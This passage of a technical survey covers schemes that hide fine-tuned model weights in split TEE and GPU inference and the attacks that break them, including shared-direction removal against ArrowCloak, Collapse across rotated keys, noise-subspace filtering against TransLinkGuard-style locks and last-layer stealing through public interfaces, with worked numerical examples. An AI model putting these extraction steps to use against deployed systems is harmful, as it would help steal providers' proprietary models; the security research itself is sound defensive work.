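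SOTER did no better on average than the others, even though it kept 20% of the weights in the TEE. TSQP did slightly better because it trains the exposed weights to differ from the public ones, but making them differ more would have reduced accuracy too much. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters also made little difference. In a separate test with rank-16 adapters, ArrowMatch scored between 1.66 and 1.70 against the same five schemes, compared with 1.75 for the white-box attacker.

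### ArrowCloak adds a shared direction

To hide a column's direction, a mask has to add something that points elsewhere. Adding a different random column to each one would bring back the dense mask that the TEE can't afford to undo. ArrowCloak saves work by adding different amounts of a single secret column, *v*, to all the columns of a matrix. It builds *v* as a random combination of the private columns themselves, and the masked version of column *wᵢ* is

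*pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers. ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns.

The small matrix used earlier to illustrate the masks has columns (2, 0) and (1, 3), so the input (1, 2) should give (2, 7). Let *v* be the sum of the two columns, (3, 3). With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the first column becomes (2, 0) + 2 × (3, 3) = (8, 6). With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, the second becomes 2 × (1, 3) + (3, 3) = (5, 9). The GPU returns 20 and 23. The TEE multiplies the input by *v* to get 9, then computes 20 − 2 × 9 = 2 and (23 − 9)/2 = 7.

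The TEE multiplies the input by *v* only once per token, however many columns the matrix has. At a width of 768, that takes 768 multiplications, plus a few operations for each output. In tests on a desktop computer with SGX, ArrowCloak took 1.42 to 1.50 times as long as Slalom, which doesn't mask the weights. ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL.

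ArrowMatch did much worse against the new mask. Its accuracy averaged 60.0%, compared with about 55.5% for the black-box attacker and 90.1% for the white-box attacker (the last two averages are calculated from the individual results). When the attacker had more data, up to half of the training set, ArrowMatch's accuracy was on average 1.10 times the black-box accuracy.

Results were less reassuring for BERT-Base on film reviews and ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's accuracy was about a third above the black-box figure. The masked columns also remained a little closer to their public counterparts than random columns would be (a cosine distance of about 0.90, against 1.00). This was weak evidence of a leak, but the experiment used an attack designed for masks that preserve direction, so it could not show how large any leak was.

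### Why the hardness claim fails

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering ArrowCloak's weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem that CoreGuard's designers had invoked for their permutation lock. Each LWE equation has the form

*b* = *a* · *s* + *e* (mod *q*)

where the solver sees *a* and *b* and has to find the secret list *s* without knowing the error *e*. For example, let *q* be 11, *s* be (2, 5) and *a* be (3, 4). The product is 26, which leaves a remainder of 4, and an error of 1 makes *b* equal to 5. Without errors, ordinary algebra would solve the equations. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow as the solver combines equations and soon hide the answer.

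The argument for ArrowCloak starts from an identity that is certainly true:

public weights = masked weights × *K* + (public weights − private weights)

*K* is the secret matrix that undoes the mask. The identity resembles LWE if *K* is treated as the secret, the masked weights as *a*, and the change from fine-tuning as the error.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* objects that this reduction runs in the wrong direction, as described for CoreGuard above, and identifies two further faults. One is that the argument converts weights to whole numbers by multiplying every matrix by the same large constant and then rounding, which breaks the equation. If 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the constant is 100, the left side becomes 50 × 40 = 2,000 and the right side becomes 20. ArrowCloak's argument does not correct for the extra factor or account for the rounding errors, as a valid version would have to.

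The other fault is statistical. Standard LWE draws *a* uniformly at random and the errors independently of it, whereas ArrowCloak derives both from the same private weights. *MOSAIC*, a July 2026 paper by Chiang and colleagues, made the related observation that replacing the fine-tuning change with fresh random noise produces results that can be distinguished from the real ones.

Wang and colleagues tried to support their claim by checking that the fine-tuning changes follow a bell curve and are spread widely enough. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* repeated both tests on other models. All 73 protected matrices in BERT passed the bell-curve test, as did 39 of 48 in GPT-2, one of 48 in a ViT classifier, and none of the 128 in each of two image-generating models. Every matrix passed the spread test, but that test is easy to pass because scaling by a larger constant before rounding increases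 the spread proportionally.

### Estimating and removing the shared direction

ArrowCloak is efficient because all the masks in a matrix point along the same line. The August 2026 attack, ArrowRevelio, exploits this by removing that direction from every column, which removes all the masks at once.

Suppose two private columns are (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 2), and the secret direction is (0, 0, 1). Adding 50 times this direction to the first column and −20 times this direction to the second gives (3, 4, 51) and (4, −3, −18). The new columns no longer resemble the originals, but their first two numbers are unchanged. An attacker who ignores the third number can match the columns to the public model as easily as before.

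The direction in a real matrix is unknown and doesn't line up with any one entry, so the attacker has to estimate it. Subtracting the average column and taking the singular value decomposition, as LoREnc does for a different purpose, reveals it as the largest component. It stands out because *v* combines hundreds of private columns and is therefore long, and because every masked column contains some of it. If *λ* measures the strength of the mask and *δ* the strength of everything else in the matrix, the angle *θ* between the estimated and true directions satisfies

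sin² *θ* ≤ 2*δ*/*λ*

Under mild conditions on the weights, *δ*/*λ* shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* as the width *n* grows, so the direction should be easier to find in wider models. In the protected matrices of ViT, BERT and GPT-2, the ratio was always below 0.0006. For ratios that small, the formula guarantees an error of at most about two degrees, but the largest error in the experiments was 0.032 degrees.

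After removing the estimated direction *u* from the masked and public columns, the attack pairs them so as to maximise the sum of their cosines, using each column exactly once. It then fits two numbers, *p* and *b*, to each pair:

masked column ≈ *p* × public column + *b* × *u*

Subtracting *bu* and dividing by *p* gives the private column, including the changes made by fine-tuning. The only part lost is the change along *u*, where the fit leaves the public model's value. That is one dimension in a column of width 768.

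In tests on six combinations of model and task, the attack correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The table shows how well the rebuilt classifiers worked.

| Model and task | Protected model's accuracy | Rebuilt model's accuracy | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
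| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A rebuilt model for outlining growths in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Two adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were harder to copy exactly. In the examples shown for an emoji adapter, the rebuilt model drew the same main subject but got some accessories, backgrounds and outlines wrong, perhaps because small errors build up over the many steps of generating an image.

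Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio needs no labels from the protected model, so limiting the number of queries does not stop it. The whole attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds.

Meeting ArrowCloak's statistical conditions did not stop the attack. BERT met them in every matrix, and the attack still matched all of its columns. When the researchers built an artificial private model by adding Gaussian noise to a public ViT, the attack matched 99.91% of the columns.

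### Adding more secret directions

A natural fix is to use several secret directions instead of one, which raises the mask's rank from 1 to *r*. The attacker must then remove *r* directions, and loses the fine-tuning changes along all of them. The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews, where each column of the weight matrix has 768 entries. The table's last column compares the amount of arithmetic needed to undo the mask with the amount needed to compute the protected products entirely inside the TEE.

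| Secret directions | Columns matched | Agreement with the protected model | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack always found the correct number of directions, because the component sizes drop sharply after the last one. Even with 512 directions removed, the remaining 256 dimensions were enough to match almost every column. But the copy became useless, since its 48.05% agreement is no better than chance on a task with only two answers.

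By then, the mask also no longer reduces the TEE's arithmetic. A provider might use 256 directions to halve the work, but at that setting the copy still agreed with the original about three-quarters of the time.

These results may also overstate the protection, because the attack stops before any training. With 512 directions, the rebuilt weights have private values in a third of their dimensions and public values in the rest. Zhang and colleagues improved similar patched models by training them with a few hundred labels, so an attacker who did the same might do better than 48.05%. It is not known whether they would do much better than a black-box attacker.

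### Comparing several versions of the mask

Several schemes, including ArrowCloak, SOTER and LoRO, change their keys from time to time so that an attacker can't collect much data under any one key. Zhou and colleagues found that this can backfire, because every new key gives the attacker another masked copy of the same private weights. Their attack, Collapse, combines these copies. It targets the general formula described earlier, which combines all four masks.

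The attacker must first match columns between copies, because each copy has its columns in a different secret order. Collapse does this by counting independent directions. For example, suppose the attacker takes 80 columns from each of two copies, and both low-rank masks have rank 2. If the two sets contain the same 80 private columns, together they span 80 + 2 + 2 = 84 independent directions. Each column in one set that has no counterpart in the other adds one more. The attacker can therefore use the count to measure how much the sets overlap, then exchange columns and count again to work out which columns match.

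The attacker next removes the low-rank masks. After correcting for scale, the attacker subtracts two copies of the same column, which cancels the private weights and leaves only the difference between the masks. Doing this for a few columns reveals the small set of directions that the two masks occupy. The masks do not affect the columns outside those directions.

Another pair of copies has masks in different directions, so it can be used to recover the missing number. Suppose the private column is (3, 4, 1). The first pair of copies leaves the third number unknown, giving (3, 4, ?). The other pair leaves the first number unknown and has twice the scale, giving (?, 8, 2). The ratio of the middle numbers, 8/4, shows that the scale is doubled, so the missing third number is 2/2 = 1.

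Four copies are therefore enough to recover the columns completely, including the part that ArrowRevelio has to replace with public values. The step that finds the mask directions can work only if the rank is at most a sixth of the column's length, or 128 at a width of 768, so a provider who raised the rank moderately might still be exposed to an attacker with several copies. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the attack only with much smaller ranks.

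The attack needs the public parent only from this point on, to put the columns in their true order, estimate the remaining scales and find the entries that the sparse mask changed, as in the attack on NNSplitter. It then trains the model on labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the task data.

The table shows the average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Target | Attacker's accuracy |
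|---|---|
| LoRO | 90.63% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% |
| TSQP | 90.53% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| All four masks together | 89.97% |
| White-box baseline | 91.11% |
| Black-box baseline | 62.51% |

Combining all four masks lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than one percentage point more than any published scheme did. Against the combination, the attacker recovered 96% of the gap between the baselines and came within 2.2 points of the white-box result in every case. The experiments reproduce only each scheme's operation on the weight matrices, not the complete system, and each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between schemes mean little.

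In these tests, the sparse mask stayed the same while the other keys changed. Zhou and colleagues describe how the attack could work if the provider also refreshed the sparse mask. The attacker would repeat the counting test on small random selections of rows, many of which would contain no altered weights. They report no results for this strategy.

A provider could avoid Collapse by never changing the keys, but ArrowRevelio needs only one copy of ArrowCloak's weights. Neither policy rescues that mask.

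### Mixing rows and columns

In all four masks, each masked column corresponds to a single private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose *sparse mixing*, which replaces each column with a combination of two. GroupCover also mixes columns, but in larger groups, so the TEE has to do more work to separate them.

In the example, the columns (2, 0) and (1, 3) might become (5, 9), which is the first plus three times the second, and (11, 21), which is twice the first plus seven times the second. The GPU returns 23 and 53 for the input (1, 2). The TEE recovers the correct outputs as 7×23 − 3×53 = 2 and 53 − 2×23 = 7. Each output takes at most two multiplications to recover, however wide the matrix is.

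Mixing columns alone isn't enough, because two mixed columns still lie in the same plane as the two private columns they came from. An attacker could look for public columns close to that plane, and a matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs to check. The proposal prevents this attack by also mixing the rows, which scrambles the entries the attacker would compare.

To keep the answer correct, the TEE mixes the input to cancel the mixing of the rows. In the example, the matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). If the provider subtracts the second row from the first, the rows become (2, −2) and (0, 3). The TEE changes the input from (1, 2) to (1, 3) by adding its first number to its second. The product is then 1×2 + 3×0 = 2 and 1×(−2) + 3×3 = 7, the same as with the original matrix and input.

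The complete design combines both kinds of mixing with the sparse and low-rank masks:

*M*₁⁻¹(*W* + *S* + *L*)*M*₂

*M*₁ mixes the inputs, its inverse mixes the rows of the weight matrix to match, and *M*₂ mixes the matrix's columns. The older masks, which reorder and rescale, are special cases in which each new column comes from only one original column. In a prototype, protecting one transformer layer of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. Preparing the inputs took longer than before, but moving data and restoring the outputs still accounted for most of the time.

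Without adaptation, the Collapse attack performed only at the black-box level on average against the design. Collapse matches columns by direction, which mixing destroys, so the result shows only that the old attack no longer works. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work.

### MOSAIC's cryptographic masks

According to a short summary on zkSecurity's news site, *MOSAIC* runs language models of around 70 billion parameters using masked matrix products, with security based on two established hard problems, LWE and Learning Parity with Noise. The second is related to LWE, but most of its equations are exact and a few are wrong. If the proof is sound, breaking the masks would require solving one of these problems, a kind of guarantee that ArrowCloak's argument failed to provide.

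The masks add a little noise to the model's outputs. The summary reports accuracy close to that of the unprotected model at ordinary 16-bit precision, and a reader commented there that the protected model matched the unprotected one on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The reader also objected that one benchmark can't show how the errors build up over long answers, which seems right.

This protection needs far more hardware than a customer's device has. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested *MOSAIC*'s code on four Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs, one trusted and three untrusted. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, roughly twice the size of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. *MOSAIC* took about half a second to generate each token, with 479 milliseconds spent on the untrusted GPUs and 43 on the trusted one.

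*Maverick*'s own system used only one untrusted GPU and generated text 10 to 12 times as fast as *MOSAIC*'s. The comparison somewhat favours *Maverick*, because its system prepared masks in advance, while *MOSAIC*'s times include making them. The systems also offer different guarantees, so a provider could not simply substitute the faster one. The larger obstacle here is that *Maverick*'s system needs a trusted GPU, and the lightweight masks exist mainly for devices that don't have one.

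### What the attacks depend on

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all need the public parent model, or one very close to it. An unrelated model with the same architecture is not enough. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports an attack on a fine-tuned GPT-2 that used an independently trained GPT-2 in place of the parent. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model scored 51.83% on a task with two possible answers, compared with 91.06% when the attack used the true parent.

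The same experiment shows that an attacker who is unsure of the parent can test the candidates. For each masked column, the researchers measured how much better the best public match was than the second best. The average difference was 0.805 for the true parent and 0.009 for the unrelated model. A provider therefore gains little by keeping the parent's name secret if the attacker can download all the likely candidates, including the parent.

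Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simpler lightweight masks may be adequate if a provider trained its model from scratch and published no related version. However, some attacks get the information they need from data crossing the boundary instead of from a public parent model.

The experiments also covered only small models. The largest, GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B, have about 1.5 billion parameters each, and most of the tasks were simple classification. Larger models probably wouldn't be safer, because the shared direction should be easier to find in a wider matrix and computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. The slowest step in ArrowRevelio grows with the cube of the number of columns, so going from a width of 768 to 4,096 would multiply the work for each matrix by about 150. That is still manageable, since the attack took 11.5 seconds on all of BERT.

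Longer fine-tuning might make more difference than size, because it would rotate the columns further and make the attacker's scale estimates less accurate. But the right column matched so much better than the next best that the private columns would have to rotate a long way before matching failed.

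## What data crossing the boundary reveals

An attacker can recover a layer by recording its inputs and outputs, without seeing its weights even in disguised form. The owner of a device can often record both, because a split model passes data between the TEE and the GPU many times per answer.

### Solving for a hidden layer

Suppose the TEE hides the matrix from the first section, with columns (3, −1) and (0.5, −4). The attacker records two inputs and their outputs:

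- (2, 1) gives (5, −3).
- (1, 1) gives (2, −3.5).

Subtracting the second pair from the first shows that (1, 0) would give (3, 0.5), which is the top row of the matrix. Subtracting that result from the second pair shows that (0, 1) would give (−1, −4), which is the bottom row, so the attacker now has all four weights.

A layer with input width *d* takes *d* such pairs. The inputs must be *linearly independent*, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. The input (4, 2) would have been useless here, because its output has to be double that of (2, 1). If the attacker stacks the inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the rows of *Y*, the weights are

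*W* = *X*⁻¹*Y*

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *SLIP-SEC* to show that a split is insecure if it sends activations unmasked. Each token supplies one input-output pair, so a long document is enough to recover a layer of width 4,096, as it was for the adapters described earlier.

An attacker who can choose a layer's inputs can get its weights without solving equations, since feeding (1, 0) and (0, 1) into a two-input layer makes it return the rows of its weight matrix. *Amulet* therefore has the TEE mask the user's input with a one-time pad, so the user can't control the values that reach the disguised layers.

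Non-linear steps slow the attacker down a little. If the TEE applies ReLU before returning the result, the attacker sees (5, 0) instead of (5, −3) and learns only that the second output was not positive. To recover a column, the attacker then needs *d* pairs in which that column's output is positive. If outputs are positive half the time, this takes about twice as many inputs.

Hiding only a small piece of a matrix makes recovery easier. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) keeps the largest singular components of a matrix on the trusted side and shows that an attacker can recover a single hidden component with a few queries. The matrix from the LoREnc example, with 10 and 2 on its diagonal, suggests why. Removing the largest component leaves 0 and 2. The attacker can see that the remaining matrix turns (1, 0) into zero, so the missing component must act on that input, and a single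 output reveals its size. *SLIP* therefore hides at least two components. If the attacker could read the activations, recovering *k* hidden components would still take only about *k* input-output pairs, so the scheme has to mask the activations as well.

### Training a replacement

If the hidden part contains several layers, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker trains a replacement on the recorded pairs instead. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to DarkneTZ in the TBNet paper. DarkneTZ's exposed layers send detailed features into the TEE, and the results come back in readable form, so an attacker can build a substitute for each hidden layer.

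Recorded activations give this attacker far more data than ordinary answers would. The 500 labels in the standard image test carry at most 415 bytes in total. One output vector of width 4,096 takes up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per number, about 20 times as much.

More data doesn't guarantee a good copy. Xie and colleagues copied an adapter from its effect on 32 texts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker saw the exact vectors leaving two hidden layers of Llama2-70B but still built a nearly useless model. The adapter was small and had no non-linear steps of its own, while the two Llama layers had well over a billion weights, and the attacker's replacements for them started from random values.

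### The last layer of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover part of a hidden layer from its outputs alone. The researchers attacked commercial models through their public interfaces, with no access to the hardware.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector by a large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. For example, if a model has three tokens, a hidden vector with one number, and the matrix (2, −1, 4), then the hidden value 3 gives the scores (6, −3, 12) and the hidden value −1 gives (−2, 1, −4). All possible outputs lie on one line. An attacker who notices this learns that the hidden width is 1 and that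 the matrix points along the line. The attacker can't learn the matrix's scale, because the matrix (1, −0.5, 2) with hidden values twice as large would give the same scores.

Carlini and colleagues did this on full-size models by collecting token scores for more prompts than the hidden width and counting the independent directions among them. The interfaces listed only the five most likely tokens, but they let customers raise any token's score. The attack raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they joined the list, compared them with the score of a fifth token, and subtracted the increase.

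The attack recovered the last matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200 in queries, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost about $2,000. The recovered matrices are correct only up to an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the small example. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

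Later work has refined the attack without getting past the last layer:

- Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the last layer of a model with a million parameters more exactly. They used the fact that normalisation forces the scores onto the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. The work of fitting the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width, so going from their model's width of 64 to 4,096 would multiply it by about 69 billion.
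- Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that a full ranking of the tokens reveals the layer approximately, even without probabilities. Listing only a small number of top tokens prevents this. They also note that few interfaces still give out probabilities.
- Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the outputs simply don't contain the information needed to go deeper. In a toy network whose inputs varied in only eight of 64 directions, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an earlier matrix undetermined.

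A thief may not need the weights that Khilar's attacker can't find, since they don't affect the model's output on any input it receives. A split model is also more exposed than one behind an interface. If data crosses the boundary unmasked at every layer, the attacker can treat each layer as a separate problem with known inputs and outputs. An attacker who can read only the vectors entering the last layer and the scores leaving it can still solve for that layer's exact matrix, with no unknown mixing.

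### Why fresh noise is slow

Slalom, TEESlice and TransLinkGuard all deal with this problem by masking activations with random noise *m*, as described earlier. The TEE sends the GPU *a* + *m* instead of the activation *a*, and must then subtract *mV* from the result, where *V* is the layer's weight matrix.

Jain and colleagues prove with a simulation argument that this is secure if the TEE draws *m* uniformly at random and never reuses it. They assume that the weights already on the device don't reveal the model.

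Computing *mV* takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, by Saini, Jiang and Liu, reports timings for LLaMA-3 8B with a lock modelled on TransLinkGuard, run on a server with SGX. For a 128-token prompt, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh noise and 3.61 seconds with noise prepared in advance. With eight prompts at once, it generated 0.5 tokens per second with fresh noise and 18.6 with prepared noise. The TEE code used a single processor thread, so a better implementation could reduce both times, but the gap would probably stay large.

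The TEE may also have too little memory to hold *V*. In LLaMA-3 8B, one layer's *V* takes 224 MB when stored as the 32-bit integers that the masking requires, and the TEE on a client device may have 128 MB or less.

### Mixing stored noise

A tempting shortcut is to prepare a small number of noise vectors, *n*₁ to *n*_K, together with their products *n*₁*V* to *n*_K*V*. For each new mask, the TEE draws random coefficients *α* and computes

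*m* = *α*₁*n*₁ + … + *α*_K*n*_K

*mV* = *α*₁(*n*₁*V*) + … + *α*_K(*n*_K*V*)

With *K* = 10, this cut the time for one layer from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

The TEE's memory limits *K*. In LLaMA-3 8B, each noise vector has 14,336 numbers and its product with *V* has 4,096. At four bytes per number, the tables for 32 layers fit into 128 MB (134,217,728 bytes) if

32 × *K* × (14,336 + 4,096) × 4 ≤ 134,217,728

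The left side is 2,359,296 × *K*, so *K* can be at most 56. In practice *K* has to be smaller, because the TEE also needs memory for its keys and for the data it is working on.

The original TransLinkGuard may not take this shortcut. Li and colleagues describe a one-time mask and say that the provider, or the TEE while offline, can compute *mV* beforehand. But a supply of one-time masks runs out quickly. The TEE can regenerate *m* from a short seed, but each *mV* takes 16 KB per layer, or about 0.5 MB per token across 32 layers. Even if the 128 MB held nothing else, it would be full after 256 tokens. The TEE could keep encrypted corrections in ordinary memory, as Slalom does, but something still has to compute them. Saini and colleagues argue that this pushes designers towards reusing noise, and their attack applies to systems that do.

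### Learning the noise and removing it

Mixing *K* stored vectors can produce an enormous number of masks, but they all lie in the same *K*-dimensional subspace. An attacker who learns that subspace can cancel every mask the TEE makes.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the TEE stores a single noise vector. The TEE adds a random multiple of this vector to the activation, then shuffles the three resulting numbers into a secret order, which the attacker wants to find. The attacker controls the GPU, so they can send the TEE any activation. They start with (0, 0, 0) and get back pure noise, for instance (3, 6, 6). Because the TEE stores only one vector, all the noise must be a multiple of (1, 2, 2). In any such multiple, the second number minus twice the first is zero, and so is the third number minus the second. Computing these two differences on the TEE's output therefore removes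 the noise.

Next, the attacker sends (1, 0, 0) to find out where the secret order puts the first number. The TEE returns (5, 10, 11), for which the two differences are 10 − 2×5 = 0 and 11 − 10 = 1. Without noise, there are only three possibilities:

| Position of the 1 | Second minus twice the first | Third minus second |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |

The secret order therefore moves the first number to third place. Sending (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would reveal the rest of the order.

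The attack on a real layer works the same way. The attacker sends zeros *K* times, plus once or twice more in case some of the noise samples happen to be dependent. From the replies, the attacker works out a set of perpendicular directions that span the noise, writes them as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and builds the filter

*C* = *I* − *QQ*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a masked activation by *C* removes everything in the noise subspace. With *K* = 10 and a width of 14,336, this still leaves 14,326 dimensions, which is plenty to recognise where each number went. One query per position then reveals the whole order.

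An attacker who doesn't know *K* can keep sending zeros until the replies stop adding new directions. The attack's success rate in the tests was 0% with fewer than *K* noise samples and 100% with *K* or more.

The attacker uses the recovered order to unlock *V*. They then set the layer's residual path to zero and repeat the procedure to find the next layer's input order, which unlocks most of that layer's other matrices. They can work through the whole model this way. The table shows how long it took to recover one layer's secret order with *K* = 10.

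| Model | Width of the masked activation | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At this rate, attacking all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours, plus some time for the second, smaller permutation in each layer. The attack program used one processor thread, but an attacker could run much of the work in parallel.

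Saini and colleagues report that the attacker's rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the GSM8K maths problems, the same as the original. The rebuilt model generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers would use.

The researchers measured the speed of the two noise methods on real SGX hardware but simulated the locking protocols for the attacks, so the results don't show that anyone has broken a product in use. A real system might also have obstacles that the simulation left out, such as limits on how often the GPU can call the TEE. But the attack relies only on the protocol's arithmetic, which a simulation can reproduce faithfully.

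Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse, this attack doesn't need a public parent model, so a provider who trained a model from scratch and published nothing related to it would be just as exposed. It also needs no labelled data or training, because it recovers the weights exactly instead of approximating them.

### The same flaw in tampering checks

SOTER and TSQP similarly reuse secrets when they check the GPU's results. Their hidden tests are mixtures of the same ten stored inputs, so the tests all lie in one ten-dimensional subspace. The attacker records two separate collections of data sent to the GPU and computes the directions they share. The real activations differ between the collections, so the shared directions are those of the tests. The attacker can then answer every test correctly and tamper with everything else. Saini and colleagues showed this in simulations that drew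 the activations from a normal distribution. Real activations have more structure, which could make the two collections overlap in other directions and the tests harder to isolate. Freivalds' algorithm, which TEESlice uses, avoids the problem because its secret vectors never leave the TEE. Jain and colleagues calculate that a false result passes such a check with probability at most *L*/*p*ᵏ, where *L* is the number of layers, *p* is the prime used for the arithmetic and *k* is the number of secret vectors per layer. With 32 layers, one vector each and a prime near 2 billion, that is about one in 67 million.

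### Possible fixes

Storing more noise vectors only delays the attack. The success rate stayed at 100% as *K* grew, and the attack time rose in proportion to *K*. To stop the attack, the stored vectors would have to span the whole space, which would take 14,336 vectors for a layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Their table would take up more than 1 GB, about four and a half times the size of the matrix *V* that it is supposed to keep out of the TEE.

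Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time doesn't help much either. Every mask still lies in the same subspace, so the attacker needs more samples to see all of it. In the tests, the attack's success rate again reached 100%.

The TEE could also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a long run of zeros, and end the session. Saini and colleagues did not test this but point out that it would not fix the underlying flaw. An attacker could probably avoid detection by recording ordinary use. In TransLinkGuard, the GPU holds the true activation just before the TEE masks it, so the attacker can match each masked vector with the original. After somewhat more than 14,336 varied tokens, the attacker can combine the recordings so that the true activations cancel out and only noise remains, which gives them the filter.

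Fresh noise stops the attack on the mask. A trusted server could prepare single-use masks and send the corrections to the device, which would avoid the slow computation in the TEE. The device would then need a network connection, which removes one of the main reasons for running the model locally. At 0.5 MB per token, a 1,000-token conversation would require downloading about 500 MB.

Even perfect noise may not protect TransLinkGuard, because of the algebra at the start of this section. In the LLaMA version, each locked layer ends by multiplying *a* by *V*, adding the residual, and putting the sum in the next layer's order. The GPU holds *a*, the residual and the reordered sum in readable form. The step from the first two to the third is linear and has 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 inputs, so recordings of about that many varied tokens should determine it completely, however well the TEE masks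 the data in between.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker who failed to imitate this step apparently retrained it using only labelled examples, not the recorded activations, which provide thousands of equations per token. Rounding, or activations that vary in too few directions, could make the solution less exact. To rule the attack out, the TEE would have to hide the activations on at least one side of the step by masking data that TransLinkGuard currently leaves on the GPU.

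## Keeping part of the model on a server

Most of the splits described so far keep the shielded part of the model in a chip that the attacker owns. A provider can instead keep that part on its own server, so the device does most of the computing and contacts the server for the rest.

With part of the model on a server, the provider no longer has to assume that a TEE can withstand attacks by its owner. *SLIP*, the Microsoft design mentioned in the last section, assumes that the attacker has unlimited physical access to the device and full administrator rights, but can reach the server only through its query interface. The server can count each customer's requests, log suspicious ones and cut off anyone who breaks the licence. Many papers assume query limits, and these controls make that assumption more realistic. But an attacker could still spread queries over many accounts, and cutting off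 a customer doesn't remove a copy they have already made.

The main drawback is that the model stops working without a connection. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* gives driving and robotics as uses that can't rely on a remote server, because they need immediate responses at all times.

### The delay from each round trip

Suppose a model has 32 layers of width 4,096, and a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the server and come back. One activation vector, at 16 bits per number, takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB. A 25 MB/s connection transfers that in a third of a millisecond, so more bandwidth would barely shorten the 40-millisecond round trip.

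With one crossing per token, the network adds 40 milliseconds to each token and limits the model to 25 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. With one crossing per layer, the delay is 32 × 40 milliseconds, or 1.28 seconds per token. Network delay would add 20 seconds to a 500-token reply in the first case and nearly 11 minutes in the second. The delays add up because each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each new token depends on the one before it.

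Bandwidth also matters for long prompts. Sending the activations for a 1,000-token prompt in both directions at all 32 layers moves about 524 MB, which takes 21 seconds at 25 MB/s.

*Speculative decoding* can reduce the wait. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens on average, the time per token falls from 1.28 seconds to about 0.43 seconds. *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) combines speculative decoding with a split that keeps the middle of the model in the cloud. It reports that the framework takes 41% to 77% less time between tokens than the systems used for comparison.

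Purely cryptographic protocols can hide both the weights and the user's text, but they also need to send messages at every layer, and these messages are much larger. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a protocol that takes 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to produce one token with GPT-2.

### How SLIP divides a matrix

SLIP splits each chosen weight matrix by singular value decomposition, as LoREnc does. The server keeps the *k* largest components and the device gets the rest:

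*W* = *W*ₛ + *W*_D

The server stores *W*ₛ as thin factors, so applying it takes little compute. With *k* = 50 and a width of 4,096, it takes 50 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 409,600 multiplications per token, 2.4% of the number needed for the full matrix.

To process an activation *a*, the server computes *aW*ₛ and sends the device *a* + *r*, where *r* is random noise. The device returns (*a* + *r*)*W*_D. The server subtracts *rW*_D, which it has prepared in advance, adds *aW*ₛ and applies the non-linear step. The noise *r* is a one-time pad modulo a large prime, as in TEESlice.

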